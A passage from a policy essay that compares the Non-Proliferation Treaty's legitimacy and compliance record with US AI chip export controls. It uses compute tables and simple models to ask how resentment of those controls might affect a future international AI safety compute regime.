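The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, similarly warned that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but added that this did not mean Iran had one. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report from November, in which Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks. In the same report, Iran reaffirms its "firm commitment" to resume its obligations when conditions permit.

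Some Iranian politicians want to go further. Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reported in *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) that lawmakers submitted a bill in September to leave the treaty. The Egyptian newspaper Veto reports that the bill's sponsor thought membership brought Iran only harm. Another member of parliament replied that more senior officials had given instructions not to leave, and that leaving would make sense only once Iran had a weapon. By mid-November a third member was calling withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). Iran had still not given notice that it would leave.

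The two lawmakers who disagreed in September were both weighing what Iran would gain and lose by leaving the treaty. Neither, as reported, argued that Iran should stay because it had given its word. Iran's continued membership after two attacks is therefore better evidence that staying in the treaty is useful than that the treaty is seen as legitimate.

The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites may have damaged the Non-Proliferation Treaty's legitimacy in other countries. Inspections are supposed to be an alternative to force, and the sites were under IAEA safeguards. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that other governments called the bombing clearly contrary to the treaty's principles. One of the attackers, Israel, has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. The United States and Britain argue that Iran had failed to cooperate fully with inspectors for two decades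 and had enriched uranium beyond any civilian need. Both complaints can be true, and a government in Cairo or Brasília may conclude that accepting inspectors does not protect a country from being bombed.

### Few new nuclear states

President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The United Nations counts 191 parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), including North Korea, whose status the other parties have never formally settled. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, considers the treaty formally universal but its authority increasingly in question.

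According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea came close to being an exception. It joined in 1985, hid some of the plutonium it had separated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Article X allows any member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, so a country can build up nuclear expertise as a member and then leave. North Korea blamed American threats and the IAEA for its withdrawal, and there is little sign that it would have stayed if the five recognized nuclear powers had disarmed faster.

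India's case is harder to reconcile with the treaty's bargain. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that a buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India could then import reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons and staying outside the treaty. South Africa, which had dismantled six bombs before joining the treaty, got no better terms for nuclear trade. The waiver plainly failed Franck's standard of coherence, because the United States had sought it mainly to build a partnership with India.

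The waiver for India also had a security case. India agreed to separate its civil nuclear programme from its military one, put more reactors under inspection and continue its pause on testing. The suppliers' group works by consensus, so Brazil and South Africa, both members, could have blocked the waiver but did not. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and didn't get it. It has since blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of material for bombs, citing its disadvantage against India. No country left the NPT over the waiver, but the waiver made that treaty harder to reach.

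Critics of the five have also written their own treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every member. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it. It entered into force in 2021, and more than 70 states have joined, none of them nuclear-armed. Negotiating a second treaty, rather than leaving the NPT to punish the five, allowed these governments to reject the inequality without giving up their neighbours' promises not to build a bomb.

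### Why have so many countries complied?

*Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* sorts the explanations that scholars have offered into national security, international pressure, norms, benefits that depend on the treaty, and domestic politics. Hurd's three motives for compliance give a rough way to compare such explanations. Suppose that a government forgoes nuclear weapons as long as

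$$b + (p \times s) + o > w$$

Here $w$ is what the weapons would be worth to the government, $b$ is what it gains from membership, $p$ is the chance of punishment, $s$ is the severity of that punishment, and $o$ is the weight the government gives to its treaty obligation. Unfairness mainly lowers $o$. If $w$ is close to zero, or if punishment is likely and severe, the government will comply even when $o$ is zero.

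**Selection.** George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. If so, high compliance is weak evidence of a treaty's authority and a poor guide to how a more demanding treaty would fare without enforcement. The NPT fits this description for most of its members. By the usual counts, only about thirty states have ever seriously explored building a bomb, so for some 160 members $w$ was probably always low. The description fits South Korea much less well, since it ratified the treaty in 1975 while it had a secret weapons programme and gave up its plan to buy a French plant for separating plutonium soon afterwards.

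**Guarantees and coercion.** The United States had threatened South Korea's nuclear finance and its alliance. An American security guarantee gives an ally less need of a bomb, which lowers $w$, and more to lose if Washington withdraws its protection, which raises $s$. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, argue that American persuasion and coercion helped keep the spread of nuclear weapons slow after 1945, though they think this policy is becoming less effective. Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), found that sanctions since the late 1970s had mostly failed to stop weapons programmes already under way, but that countries heavily dependent on the United States had rarely started one because the threat of sanctions deterred them.

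American pressure was never uniform. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington wanted Pakistan's help. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), Hal Brands quotes the US defence secretary Harold Brown on Pakistan's nuclear programme: "we will now set that aside for the time being". Brands also asks whether the American promise or the American troops on their soil reassured front-line allies such as West Germany.

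**Great-power collusion.** Coercion takes less effort if the great powers do not undercut each other. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty worked because the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to force reluctant states into line. The superpowers could sustain this only because most states complied voluntarily under the wider bargain. Coe and Vaynman document the collusion in the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and find support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

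Leopoldo Nuti, a historian in the same forum, thinks they neglect the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany and to the strategic parity that pushed both superpowers to accept the status quo. *Into the bargain* partly reverses the causation, treating détente more as a result of nuclear diplomacy than as its cause. These objections concern why the superpowers cooperated, so they do less to weaken the claim that this cooperation made the consequences of defiance severe.

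In 2026 the collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe seemed to break down. In May the five nuclear-weapon states acted together to protect their own arsenals from new commitments, but in September they split over reporting Iran. If collusion held the treaty together, that split is more worrying than three failed conferences. Collusion is also the largest difference between the NPT and chip controls, because the United States and China are competing for third countries' support and each gains when a country resists the other's rules.

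*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the most careful attempt to measure the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that this is difficult because countries choose whether to join. Those that never wanted a bomb join gladly, so members would proliferate less than non-members even if the treaty did nothing. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

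Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year. They then matched members with non-members that were similar on this estimate and on other variables, and compared how often each group sought nuclear weapons. The estimated probability of seeking them in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

The matching can only use what researchers can observe, and governments that want a bomb have strong reasons to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks suggest that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. CSIS regards their study as the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that anyone can fully identify the effect, since nobody can randomly assign countries to the treaty. Even a perfect estimate would not show how much legitimacy mattered, because it would combine the effects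 of inspections, nuclear trade, the threat of sanctions and a sense of obligation.

Nina Tannenwald argued in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013) that members' views of the treaty's fairness affect their willingness to support it. Her evidence is mostly what governments have said and done in negotiations, so it provides no estimate comparable to Fuhrmann and Lupu's. In the 1990s, the United States and Russia made large cuts to their arsenals while South Africa, Argentina and Brazil joined the treaty and the members made it permanent. This fits her argument, but American power was also at its height, which would have produced much the same pattern.

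### What the dispute has cost

A request that governments can refuse without breaking the treaty is a better test of contested legitimacy than mass exit would be, because few members want a bomb and those that do risk severe punishment. The IAEA's Additional Protocol is such a request. The agency adopted it in 1997 because Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it declared. The protocol gives inspectors more information and short-notice access to places a country has not declared as nuclear. Each country decides whether to accept it.

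More than 140 states have adopted the Additional Protocol to their nuclear safeguards agreements, but Brazil has not. In its 2008 national defence strategy, Brazil refused to accept additional restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on their own disarmament. Egypt takes a similar position over Israel, which is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Both countries also have other motives. Brazil wants to protect the design of its centrifuges, and its navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Egypt borders an undeclared nuclear power. All six members of the New Agenda Coalition want faster disarmament, but four of them (Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) have accepted the protocol. In this small group, a shared sense of unfairness was evidently not enough to make a country refuse. It probably matters most where a government already has something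 to protect and can use the unfairness as a respectable reason to say no.

Unfairness also seems to have made it harder to add new restrictions. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to every country that did not already have a working full-scale plant. This would have created a second permanent division between haves and have-nots, and limited what many members considered their right under Article IV. Canada and others with commercial ambitions resisted. In 2011 the suppliers settled on a list of criteria instead, and worded the inspections criterion so that Brazil and Argentina could meet it through the agency that inspects both countries' sites.

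The prohibition treaty shows the same limit. Its negotiators required members to keep the inspections they already had, but did not require the stricter ones in the Additional Protocol. Even the governments that most wanted nuclear weapons gone were unwilling, as a group, to make those stricter inspections a condition of their own membership.

These setbacks are modest compared with the spread of nuclear weapons to another ten or fifteen countries. They still matter, because the protocol exists to detect the next secret programme. They also affect the parts of the treaty that depend on cooperation nobody can easily compel.

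### How chips differ from bombs

A country that joins the NPT gives up nuclear weapons, which have no civilian use, and can still run reactors and sell electricity. A company that cannot get advanced chips loses their civilian uses too, because civilian and military users need the same ones. In this respect chips are more like centrifuges, which can make reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how long they run. The NPT's worst disputes have also been over enrichment, with Iran and to a lesser extent with Brazil, so this comparison is less reassuring for chip controls than the treaty's overall record.

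Chips also involve far more money than uranium enrichment. Megaspeed's reported $12 billion in deals with Nvidia is very roughly what the whole world spends on enriching uranium in a year. Pressure to relax the rules or ignore violations should be correspondingly greater, and $w$ is well above zero for almost every country with a data centre industry.

AI chips also have more users than nuclear reactors do. About thirty countries run nuclear power plants, with a little over 400 reactors between them, and most of the operators are large companies that their governments know well. Hospitals, banks, universities and start-ups all want AI chips, so more people have a direct reason to resent a refusal. Inspectors would also have many more places to visit, and the equipment is easy to move, since a server with eight chips fits in a van.

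Third countries never consented to chip controls. Members of the NPT joined it voluntarily and agreed in 1995 to make it permanent, so an official who wants to comply can say that the country gave its word. A Malaysian official can't make that argument for an American regulation. The United States, however, has made no promise about chips comparable to Article VI, the NPT's commitment to pursue disarmament, so it can't be accused of breaking one. Malaysia also has no review conference where it can object and no treaty to withdraw from, so it can only find other suppliers or help less with enforcement.

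Argentina and Brazil each had a security reason to welcome nuclear limits on the other. Neighbours subject to chip controls gain little from each other's restraint. If Washington limits chips for both Malaysia and Indonesia, neither is noticeably safer, and each would prefer to be the one with the exemption.

The short useful life of AI chips partly helps the supplier. A chip may be out of date in about five years, whereas Iran's enriched uranium will remain usable indefinitely. A country that obtains banned chips therefore has to keep getting more, and a supplier can punish it by refusing to sell it the next generation. This gives Washington repeated leverage for as long as nobody else sells comparable chips. But unlike the NPT's negotiators, who had to agree on their cut-off date only once, officials must keep revising the chip limits, and every revision reopens the argument about which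 countries belong on which list.

Chip controls thus depend more than the NPT does on the supplier's power, and if that power weakens, other countries have less obligation to keep complying. Malaysia could meet every American licence condition and still decline to collect the import and end-user records that would make diversion easier to find. Similarly, Brazil has declined the Additional Protocol for almost thirty years without leaving the NPT.

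## Would a safety-based compute regime inherit resentment of today's controls?

No international body yet limits compute because of the dangers of AI itself, so nobody can observe whether resentment of US chip controls would spread to such a body. The argument that it would combines several claims, some much better supported than others. The best supported is that other governments now expect Washington to cut off access without warning. This expectation would do little harm to a safety regime while only a few countries can train the most powerful models, but it would do more once training is cheap enough for many others.

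### Proposals so far

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. To be certified, a country would need laws that met agreed standards and a regulator able to enforce them. Members would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries. In one version, national regulators would license any model trained with more than $10^{24}$ operations and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A small country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies on its behalf, and countries without frontier AI would have seats on the board.

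Other proposals would stop the largest training runs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring above $10^{22}$. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, and the coalition would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out.

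AI companies have recently called for restraint themselves. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported in September that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both thought AI development needed to slow down. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, so the limits would not be on compute. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that their post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

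### How resentment could carry over

The case that today's controls would damage a later safety regime has five steps:

1. Washington restricted chips for national-security reasons first, so other governments will not believe it when it cites safety.
2. The same US agency would run both sets of rules.
3. Governments that have seen American officials use wide discretion will expect them to do it again.
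4. Buyers who cannot rely on American chips will find other suppliers, so threatening to withhold chips will achieve less.
5. Offended governments will withhold votes, inspections or sites for monitored data centres.

A government might distrust a safety regime for any one of the five reasons, such as its motive, its staff or its unpredictability. But that distrust damages the regime only if the government has something the regime needs and can withhold it without serious harm to itself.

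### Would anyone believe the safety reason?

One way to test a safety reason is to compare a limit with the danger it is supposed to prevent. The November 2026 rule's limit on computing for Chinese-headquartered companies is about 760 H100s. The time a training run takes is

$$t = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{chips} \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4}$$

assuming, as before, that each H100 runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed. On 50,000 H100s, the 2025 quota for a middle country, a run of $10^{26}$ operations takes about 5.1 million seconds, or 58 days. On 760 it takes about 333 million seconds, or ten and a half years.

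| Cluster | $10^{22}$ operations | $10^{24}$ operations | $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 96 H100s | 3 days | 10 months | 83 years |
| 760 H100s | 9 hours | 38 days | 10.5 years |
| 50,000 H100s | 8 minutes | 14 hours | 58 days |

No developer would wait a decade for a model, so a limit this low needs a justification other than frontier training. One is the risk that customers would combine small rentals. Another is that people who want to misuse AI can run a model that somebody else trained. At eight chips per server, 760 H100s fill 95 servers, each of which could run a large model for many users at once. A customer could also train a smaller but still useful model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in early 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, which 760 H100s could perform in five months.

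The rule's remote-access limit looks generous beside the strictest safety proposals. A Chinese company using 760 H100s could break the proposed ban on training above $10^{24}$ operations in less than six weeks. A safety regulator could therefore defend the size of the limit, but would find it harder to explain why it covers a Chinese company and not a Norwegian one. The Norwegian company could rent 50,000 H100s in the same data centre and finish a run of $10^{26}$ operations in two months.

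Policy experts also mix the two purposes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends compute thresholds, limits on how people use finished models, and identity checks on cloud customers, partly because US adversaries would find it much harder to evade all three than one or two. An Indonesian official who read this could reasonably wonder whether a threshold was meant to prevent dangerous models or to stop China from developing its own.

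The United States has come closest to using export controls for safety in June 2026. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). The bureau cited a possible "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards against using a model for cyber-attacks. The order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own staff (Froman, *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

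A broken safeguard is as dangerous with an American user as with a Canadian one, so the order gave foreigners good reason to doubt that safety was the only motive. The order probably singled out foreigners because officials used the power they had available, export law, which is about foreigners. But other governments judge an order by what it does, and this one treated nationality as the danger.

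Some evidence suggests that governments can separate the two reasons. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that nearly all the jurisdictions that govern general-purpose AI address the same four functions, in similar terms and with the same few international reference points. Resentment of chip controls has not kept them from regulating AI. However, only the European Union and South Korea combine a definition of the models they regulate with a numerical trigger, the sort of rule a compute regime would need.

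A dispute among people who work on AI policy comes closer to explaining the disbelief. Zilan Qian argued that Americans who call export controls "AI safety" make it harder to work with Chinese researchers on other risks. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a blog essay written in reply, accepts this but maintains that the controls do reduce danger, because fewer people end up controlling powerful AI. According to the essay, people cannot agree on who those few should be. Both writers are mainly concerned with China, but a Brazilian could also agree that powerful AI is safer when few people control it and still object to Americans choosing those people.

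### Who would decide?

The Bureau of Industry and Security runs the chip controls and issued the June order. It already has licensing officers, inspectors abroad and records of chip sales, so Washington would probably give it much of the work under a safety regime.

An independent certifying body would only partly protect a safety-based regime from resentment of today's controls. Trager and colleagues expect that certification would be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, because other considerations already shape US export decisions. Malaysia could pass every safety test and still need an American licence, which officials could refuse because of the nationality of a data centre's customers. After a few such refusals, Malaysians would have little reason to distinguish the safety certificate from the licence.

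Civil aviation suggests that a regime can survive this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits countries against them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also makes its own assessments, and can stop airlines from flying to the United States if their home country falls short. Other countries tolerate both. But the FAA assesses whether regulators keep aircraft safe, whereas the US Bureau of Industry and Security gave the United Arab Emirates easier access to chips partly because of its investments and its help in a war.

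*Export Controls Are AI Safety* notes that one set of organisations usually works on controls and another on cooperation. The US government and the think tank RAND work on controls, while METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, work on cooperation. This separation can help researchers keep talking, but it helps chip buyers less because METR cannot grant export licences.

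### Expecting the next surprise

Froman still had no access to Fable 5 when he wrote on 26 June, two weeks after the order. Washington had reversed the order by 1 July. Martindale (2026) reports in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that US regulations could cut off their projects so suddenly. CEPA, a Washington institute that studies Europe, judged that the government had overstated the added risk and that doubts about the United States as a partner were justified. The Atlantic Council warns in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) that, until Congress acts, American developers' main products can be suspended with little notice.

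These views come from politicians and commentators, mostly in rich countries, not from a survey. They still support the claim about discretion better than any evidence supports the claim about motives, because the claim about discretion doesn't require guessing what American officials were thinking. The officials cut off access without notice and restored it within three weeks. Canada's place in the favoured group under the 2025 chip rule did not protect it.

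Surprise rule changes would be hard to rule out under a safety regime, because thresholds have to change as the technology does. The institute's draft agreement would require only a small number of governments to change its terms, so that they could act fast. OpenAI's proposed limits are also meant to change over time. A country that joined would be accepting future limits that nobody could yet specify, and the United States would have a large part in setting them.

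### Can buyers go elsewhere?

Few governments have moved to Chinese chips so far, and Chinese models have spread mostly because they are free and good. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the June order gave countries another reason to turn to Chinese AI. The Chinese lab Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order with a promise of borderless access, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. But models take longer than a day to develop, so the order can explain only how Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 and perhaps when the lab released it.

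They also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Chinese open models accounted for less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. The change is striking, but most of that period came before the June order, and OpenRouter's users are by definition looking for alternatives.

Open models would weaken a compute regime even if Huawei never exported a chip, because a cap on training cannot recall models people have already downloaded. The institute's draft therefore concentrates on preventing new training. According to the draft, once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training, which would be much more intrusive.

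The supply of chips depends on a different group of countries. The MIT Center for International Studies stresses that Washington cannot substantially slow China without its allies in the chip supply chain, which include Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A safety regime could survive Brazil buying from Huawei, but not the Netherlands selling its best chipmaking machines to anyone who asked. All three allies were in the favoured group in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that if Washington restricted chips even for close allies, Japan and the Netherlands might refuse further limits on equipment sales to China, and Washington would have few ways to make them comply. Washington has so far been prudent in treating the countries it most needs better than the rest, but this leaves most of the resentment in countries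 that a safety regime might need later.

### What could an offended government withhold?

A General Assembly vote probably matters least, because the United States and China could make an agreement without asking the Assembly, and it could not stop them.

Help with inspections matters much more. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two servers. A regime that had to know about every larger cluster would depend on customs officers, police and electricity companies in nearly every country. The institute's draft would locate existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, power use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. An offended government could obstruct this work without openly refusing, by underfunding the office that keeps the register or taking two months to answer a request. Brazil's refusal of stricter nuclear inspections suggests that grievances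 damage a regime by weakening cooperation with inspections.

Hosting data centres can help a safety regime or undermine it. A country that refused to host a monitored data centre would usually just send the investment to a neighbour. But a country that took in developers trying to escape the rules could undo what all the other countries had achieved, and it would need only a good power supply and a source of chips.

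There is little sign of this kind of refusal yet. Singapore and Malaysia offered more help with enforcement after the November rule, though mainly against smuggling. A safety regime would call for them to inspect companies that are operating lawfully, and their willingness to stop smugglers is weak evidence that they would agree to that.

### How long will only a few countries matter?

One reply to the erosion argument is that a safety regime would not need most third countries at first, so resentment in a country like Kenya could do very little harm to a small founding group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without worldwide enforcement, would probably last a couple of years before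 someone else did. Trager and colleagues also suggest starting with a small group if a broad agreement proves too slow.

This reply gets weaker as training gets cheaper. If the legal limit stays at a fixed number of operations, each improvement in chips lets more buyers reach it. If governments want to keep the same level of danger out of reach, they have to lower the limit, because better methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations. On past trends, the number of operations needed for a given ability falls to about a third each year. The number of H100s needed to match today's $10^{26}$-operation run within 100 days after $n$ years would then be

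$$N(n) = \frac{10^{26} / 3^n}{989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx \frac{29{,}300}{3^n}$$

where $8.64 \times 10^6$ is the number of seconds in 100 days.

| Years from now | H100s needed | Cost at $50,000 per installed chip | A project of at least that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,300 | $1.5 billion | Humain's 2025 licence in Saudi Arabia |
| 2 | 3,300 | $163 million | Brazil's planned public supercomputer |
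| 3 | 1,100 | $54 million | Cassava's first site in South Africa |
| 5 | 120 | $6 million | Many universities |

In five years, even the University of Tarapacá's cluster in Chile, equal to 96 H100s, would be only slightly too small for the run, and the university could compensate by letting it take four months. The table also leaves out improvements in chips, which would make the dates earlier.

Past trends may slow, but they could also speed up. One invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, is thought to have saved about two years' worth of computing at once. The institute's draft would slow the trend by restricting research into better training methods. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Some of them work in third countries, so a regime that began with two governments' data centres would soon reach Brazilian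 and Indian researchers too.

For two or three years, a regime might thus be able to ignore most of the countries that resent chip controls. After that it would need their cooperation, and they would have seen how it treated them before it needed their help.

### Does denial keep a later regime possible?

Supporters of controls can argue that a safety regime needs the leverage that controls preserve. If American companies had sold chips freely everywhere, inspectors would have far more clusters to find, and the coalition would have less to offer a country for joining. The institute's agreement does not discuss whether today's US rules are good ones, but it warns that the longer governments wait, the further chips spread and the harder they are to track. Licences also leave records of who bought what, which later inspectors would badly need. The Carnegie Endowment similarly thought that Washington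 would lose its leverage over countries that have not taken sides if it lifted most controls.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls have used up American leverage over China. Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones during three years of restrictions, which may have forced China to build a cheaper and more independent industry. The narrower gap does not prove this, since it might have closed faster without the restrictions. Better evidence is that Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying Nvidia's H200 after Washington allowed some sales. China apparently wants its own chip industry more than the extra computing power, so selling it more chips now would probably not make it dependent again.

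Both sides could be right about different countries. The United States may have little leverage left over China but a good deal over Malaysia, as long as China has few chips to export. If so, the controls on third countries do provide time to negotiate a safety regime, though that time is wasted if nobody negotiates one. The controls also burden the governments whose help such a regime would later need.

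### Interest and resentment in one calculation

Governments often set aside a grievance when they are offered enough in return, as the Gulf states did. Trager and colleagues rely on this when they tie certification to trade. They cite a 2022 study which found that treaties mostly fail to achieve their aims, but that those enforced through trade or finance do much better. ORF America, a think tank in Washington, suggests offering countries such as India and Brazil help with AI infrastructure if they cooperate with the United States on safety. It also expects this to strengthen American leadership over global rules, which would confirm many of these governments' suspicion that such leadership is the aim.

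A simple model shows when resentment would change a decision. Suppose a country joins a safety regime if

$$A + F > C + O$$

where $A$ is the value of the chips and services that members get, $F$ is how fair the government thinks the regime is (negative if it resents it), $C$ is the cost of the limits and inspections, and $O$ is the value of its outside option. The material balance is $M = A - C - O$, and the country joins if $M + F$ is above zero.

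In a hypothetical example, ten countries have material balances of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −3 and −5, and all judge the regime's fairness in the same way.

| Situation | $F$ | Change in $O$ | Countries that join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments think the regime fair | +1.5 | none | 8 |
| Governments resent it | −1.5 | none | 5 |
| They think it fair, but China sells chips to outsiders | +1.5 | +3 | 5 |
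| They resent it, and China sells chips to outsiders | −1.5 | +3 | 2 |
| They resent it, but China joins and refuses outsiders | −1.5 | −3 | 8 |
| China joins, and governments resent rule by two powers | −3 | −3 | 6 |

Resentment changes a country's decision to join only where its material gains and losses nearly cancel. This result does not depend on the invented numbers, although the counts do. Saudi Arabia has a great deal to gain from American chips and would probably join a regime it disliked. Brazil wants fewer chips and is already talking to Huawei, so its gains and losses may be more evenly balanced.

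Whether China joined the regime could matter more than resentment of Washington. If it did, resentful countries would have nowhere else to buy chips, which is how the two superpowers are said to have enforced the nuclear treaty. If China stayed out and had chips to spare, those countries could more easily act on their grievances by buying from it.

In the model, joining is a single decision and every country counts equally. But a country can join and then do the minimum, and losing one country with large data centres would matter more than losing five without any. Access and fairness also affect each other, because a government that has waited a year for a licence may stop believing that it will get access or be treated fairly.

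### Could an equal rule start afresh?

Unlike the chip controls, a safety regime could bind the countries that made it. If American and Chinese labs had to stop at the same threshold as everyone else, a Malaysian minister could no longer say that the rule existed to keep others behind. OpenAI's statement that its pause in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost" is a small example of evidence that might persuade people, because a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would not have stopped its own work. But a voluntary pause is still much weaker than a binding rule, because the company can end it on its own.

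The draft agreements would go much further than that, and many governments would probably consider them afresh. But equal limits on new training would not put everyone in an equal position, because the institute's draft would let people keep using the models they already have. Many leading models took more than $10^{24}$ operations to train, and most of the companies that own them are American or Chinese. An Indonesian laboratory and OpenAI would face the same limit on training, but OpenAI would already own models above it. DeepSeek-R1 is open to everyone, but the best American models are not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date had a similar effect for nuclear weapons.

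## What terms could make a compute regime acceptable to third countries?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in both rich and poor countries. Developing countries got more time, and from 1991 richer members paid much of their cost of complying. The Protocol now has 198 parties, more than the UN has members, which is good evidence that nearly every government will accept a strict limit on a useful technology if the terms suit it. Nobody has made a comparable offer on AI. The UN Secretary-General wants $3 billion for a global AI fund, but no government or company has publicly reported paying into it.

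### Who would an equal limit restrict?

The US quotas of January 2025 set limits by country, whereas a universal use threshold would limit what anyone may do with chips. It could, for example, require permission for every training run above a certain size, whether in California or Johor. The table shows how long three hypothetical buyers would take to reach two possible thresholds if they used all their chips at 40 per cent of peak speed. The buyers are a Kenyan university with 500 H100s, a Malaysian cloud company with 20,000, and an American frontier laboratory with 100,000 in a US data centre.

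| Buyer | Under the 2025 quota | Time to reach $10^{26}$ operations | Time to reach $10^{24}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan university | Exempt as a small order | 16 years | 59 days |
| Malaysian cloud company | 40 per cent of the national quota, unless vetted | 146 days | 35 hours |
| US laboratory | No limit at home | 29 days | 7 hours |

Only the Malaysian company would have had to worry about the quota. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of November 2026, that company needs a licence for all its chips, while the other two buyers need none. A universal threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would mostly restrict the American laboratory, which could reach it in a month. The Malaysian company could then buy as many chips as it could afford, and would need permission only if a customer wanted most of them for several months. The same rule would apply to customers from Shenzhen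 and Oslo.

Equal rules can still be harsh. The Kenyan university would reach a limit of $10^{24}$ operations in two months, although the American quota would not have restricted it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would also require the university to keep its chips in a monitored site, because the treaty allows only 16 H100s outside one. A minister in Nairobi might reasonably prefer a rule that doesn't affect Kenyan universities, even if it is unfair, over a fair rule that subjects them to inspections.

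Powerful states have sometimes accepted equal limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for every member, including Russia and the United States, which held more than 90% of the declared stock. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023, each years after the deadline. Equal rules did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined, but Syria could not complain that the treaty let other members keep theirs.

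The United States gave up little by agreeing to the chemical weapons treaty. In 1985, more than seven years before the treaty opened for signature, Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the country's older chemical weapons. Frontier AI is different because American and Chinese leaders expect wealth and military power from it. They would probably refuse an equal limit unless they came to fear the technology, or each other's use of it, more than losing the lead.

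### Letting poorer countries comply later

The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to act first. They had stopped using virtually all CFCs, the best-known chemicals the treaty covered, by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010, according to CSRwire. The later deadline was fair because rich countries had done most of the damage, and it was tolerable because each extra tonne of CFCs did only a little harm.

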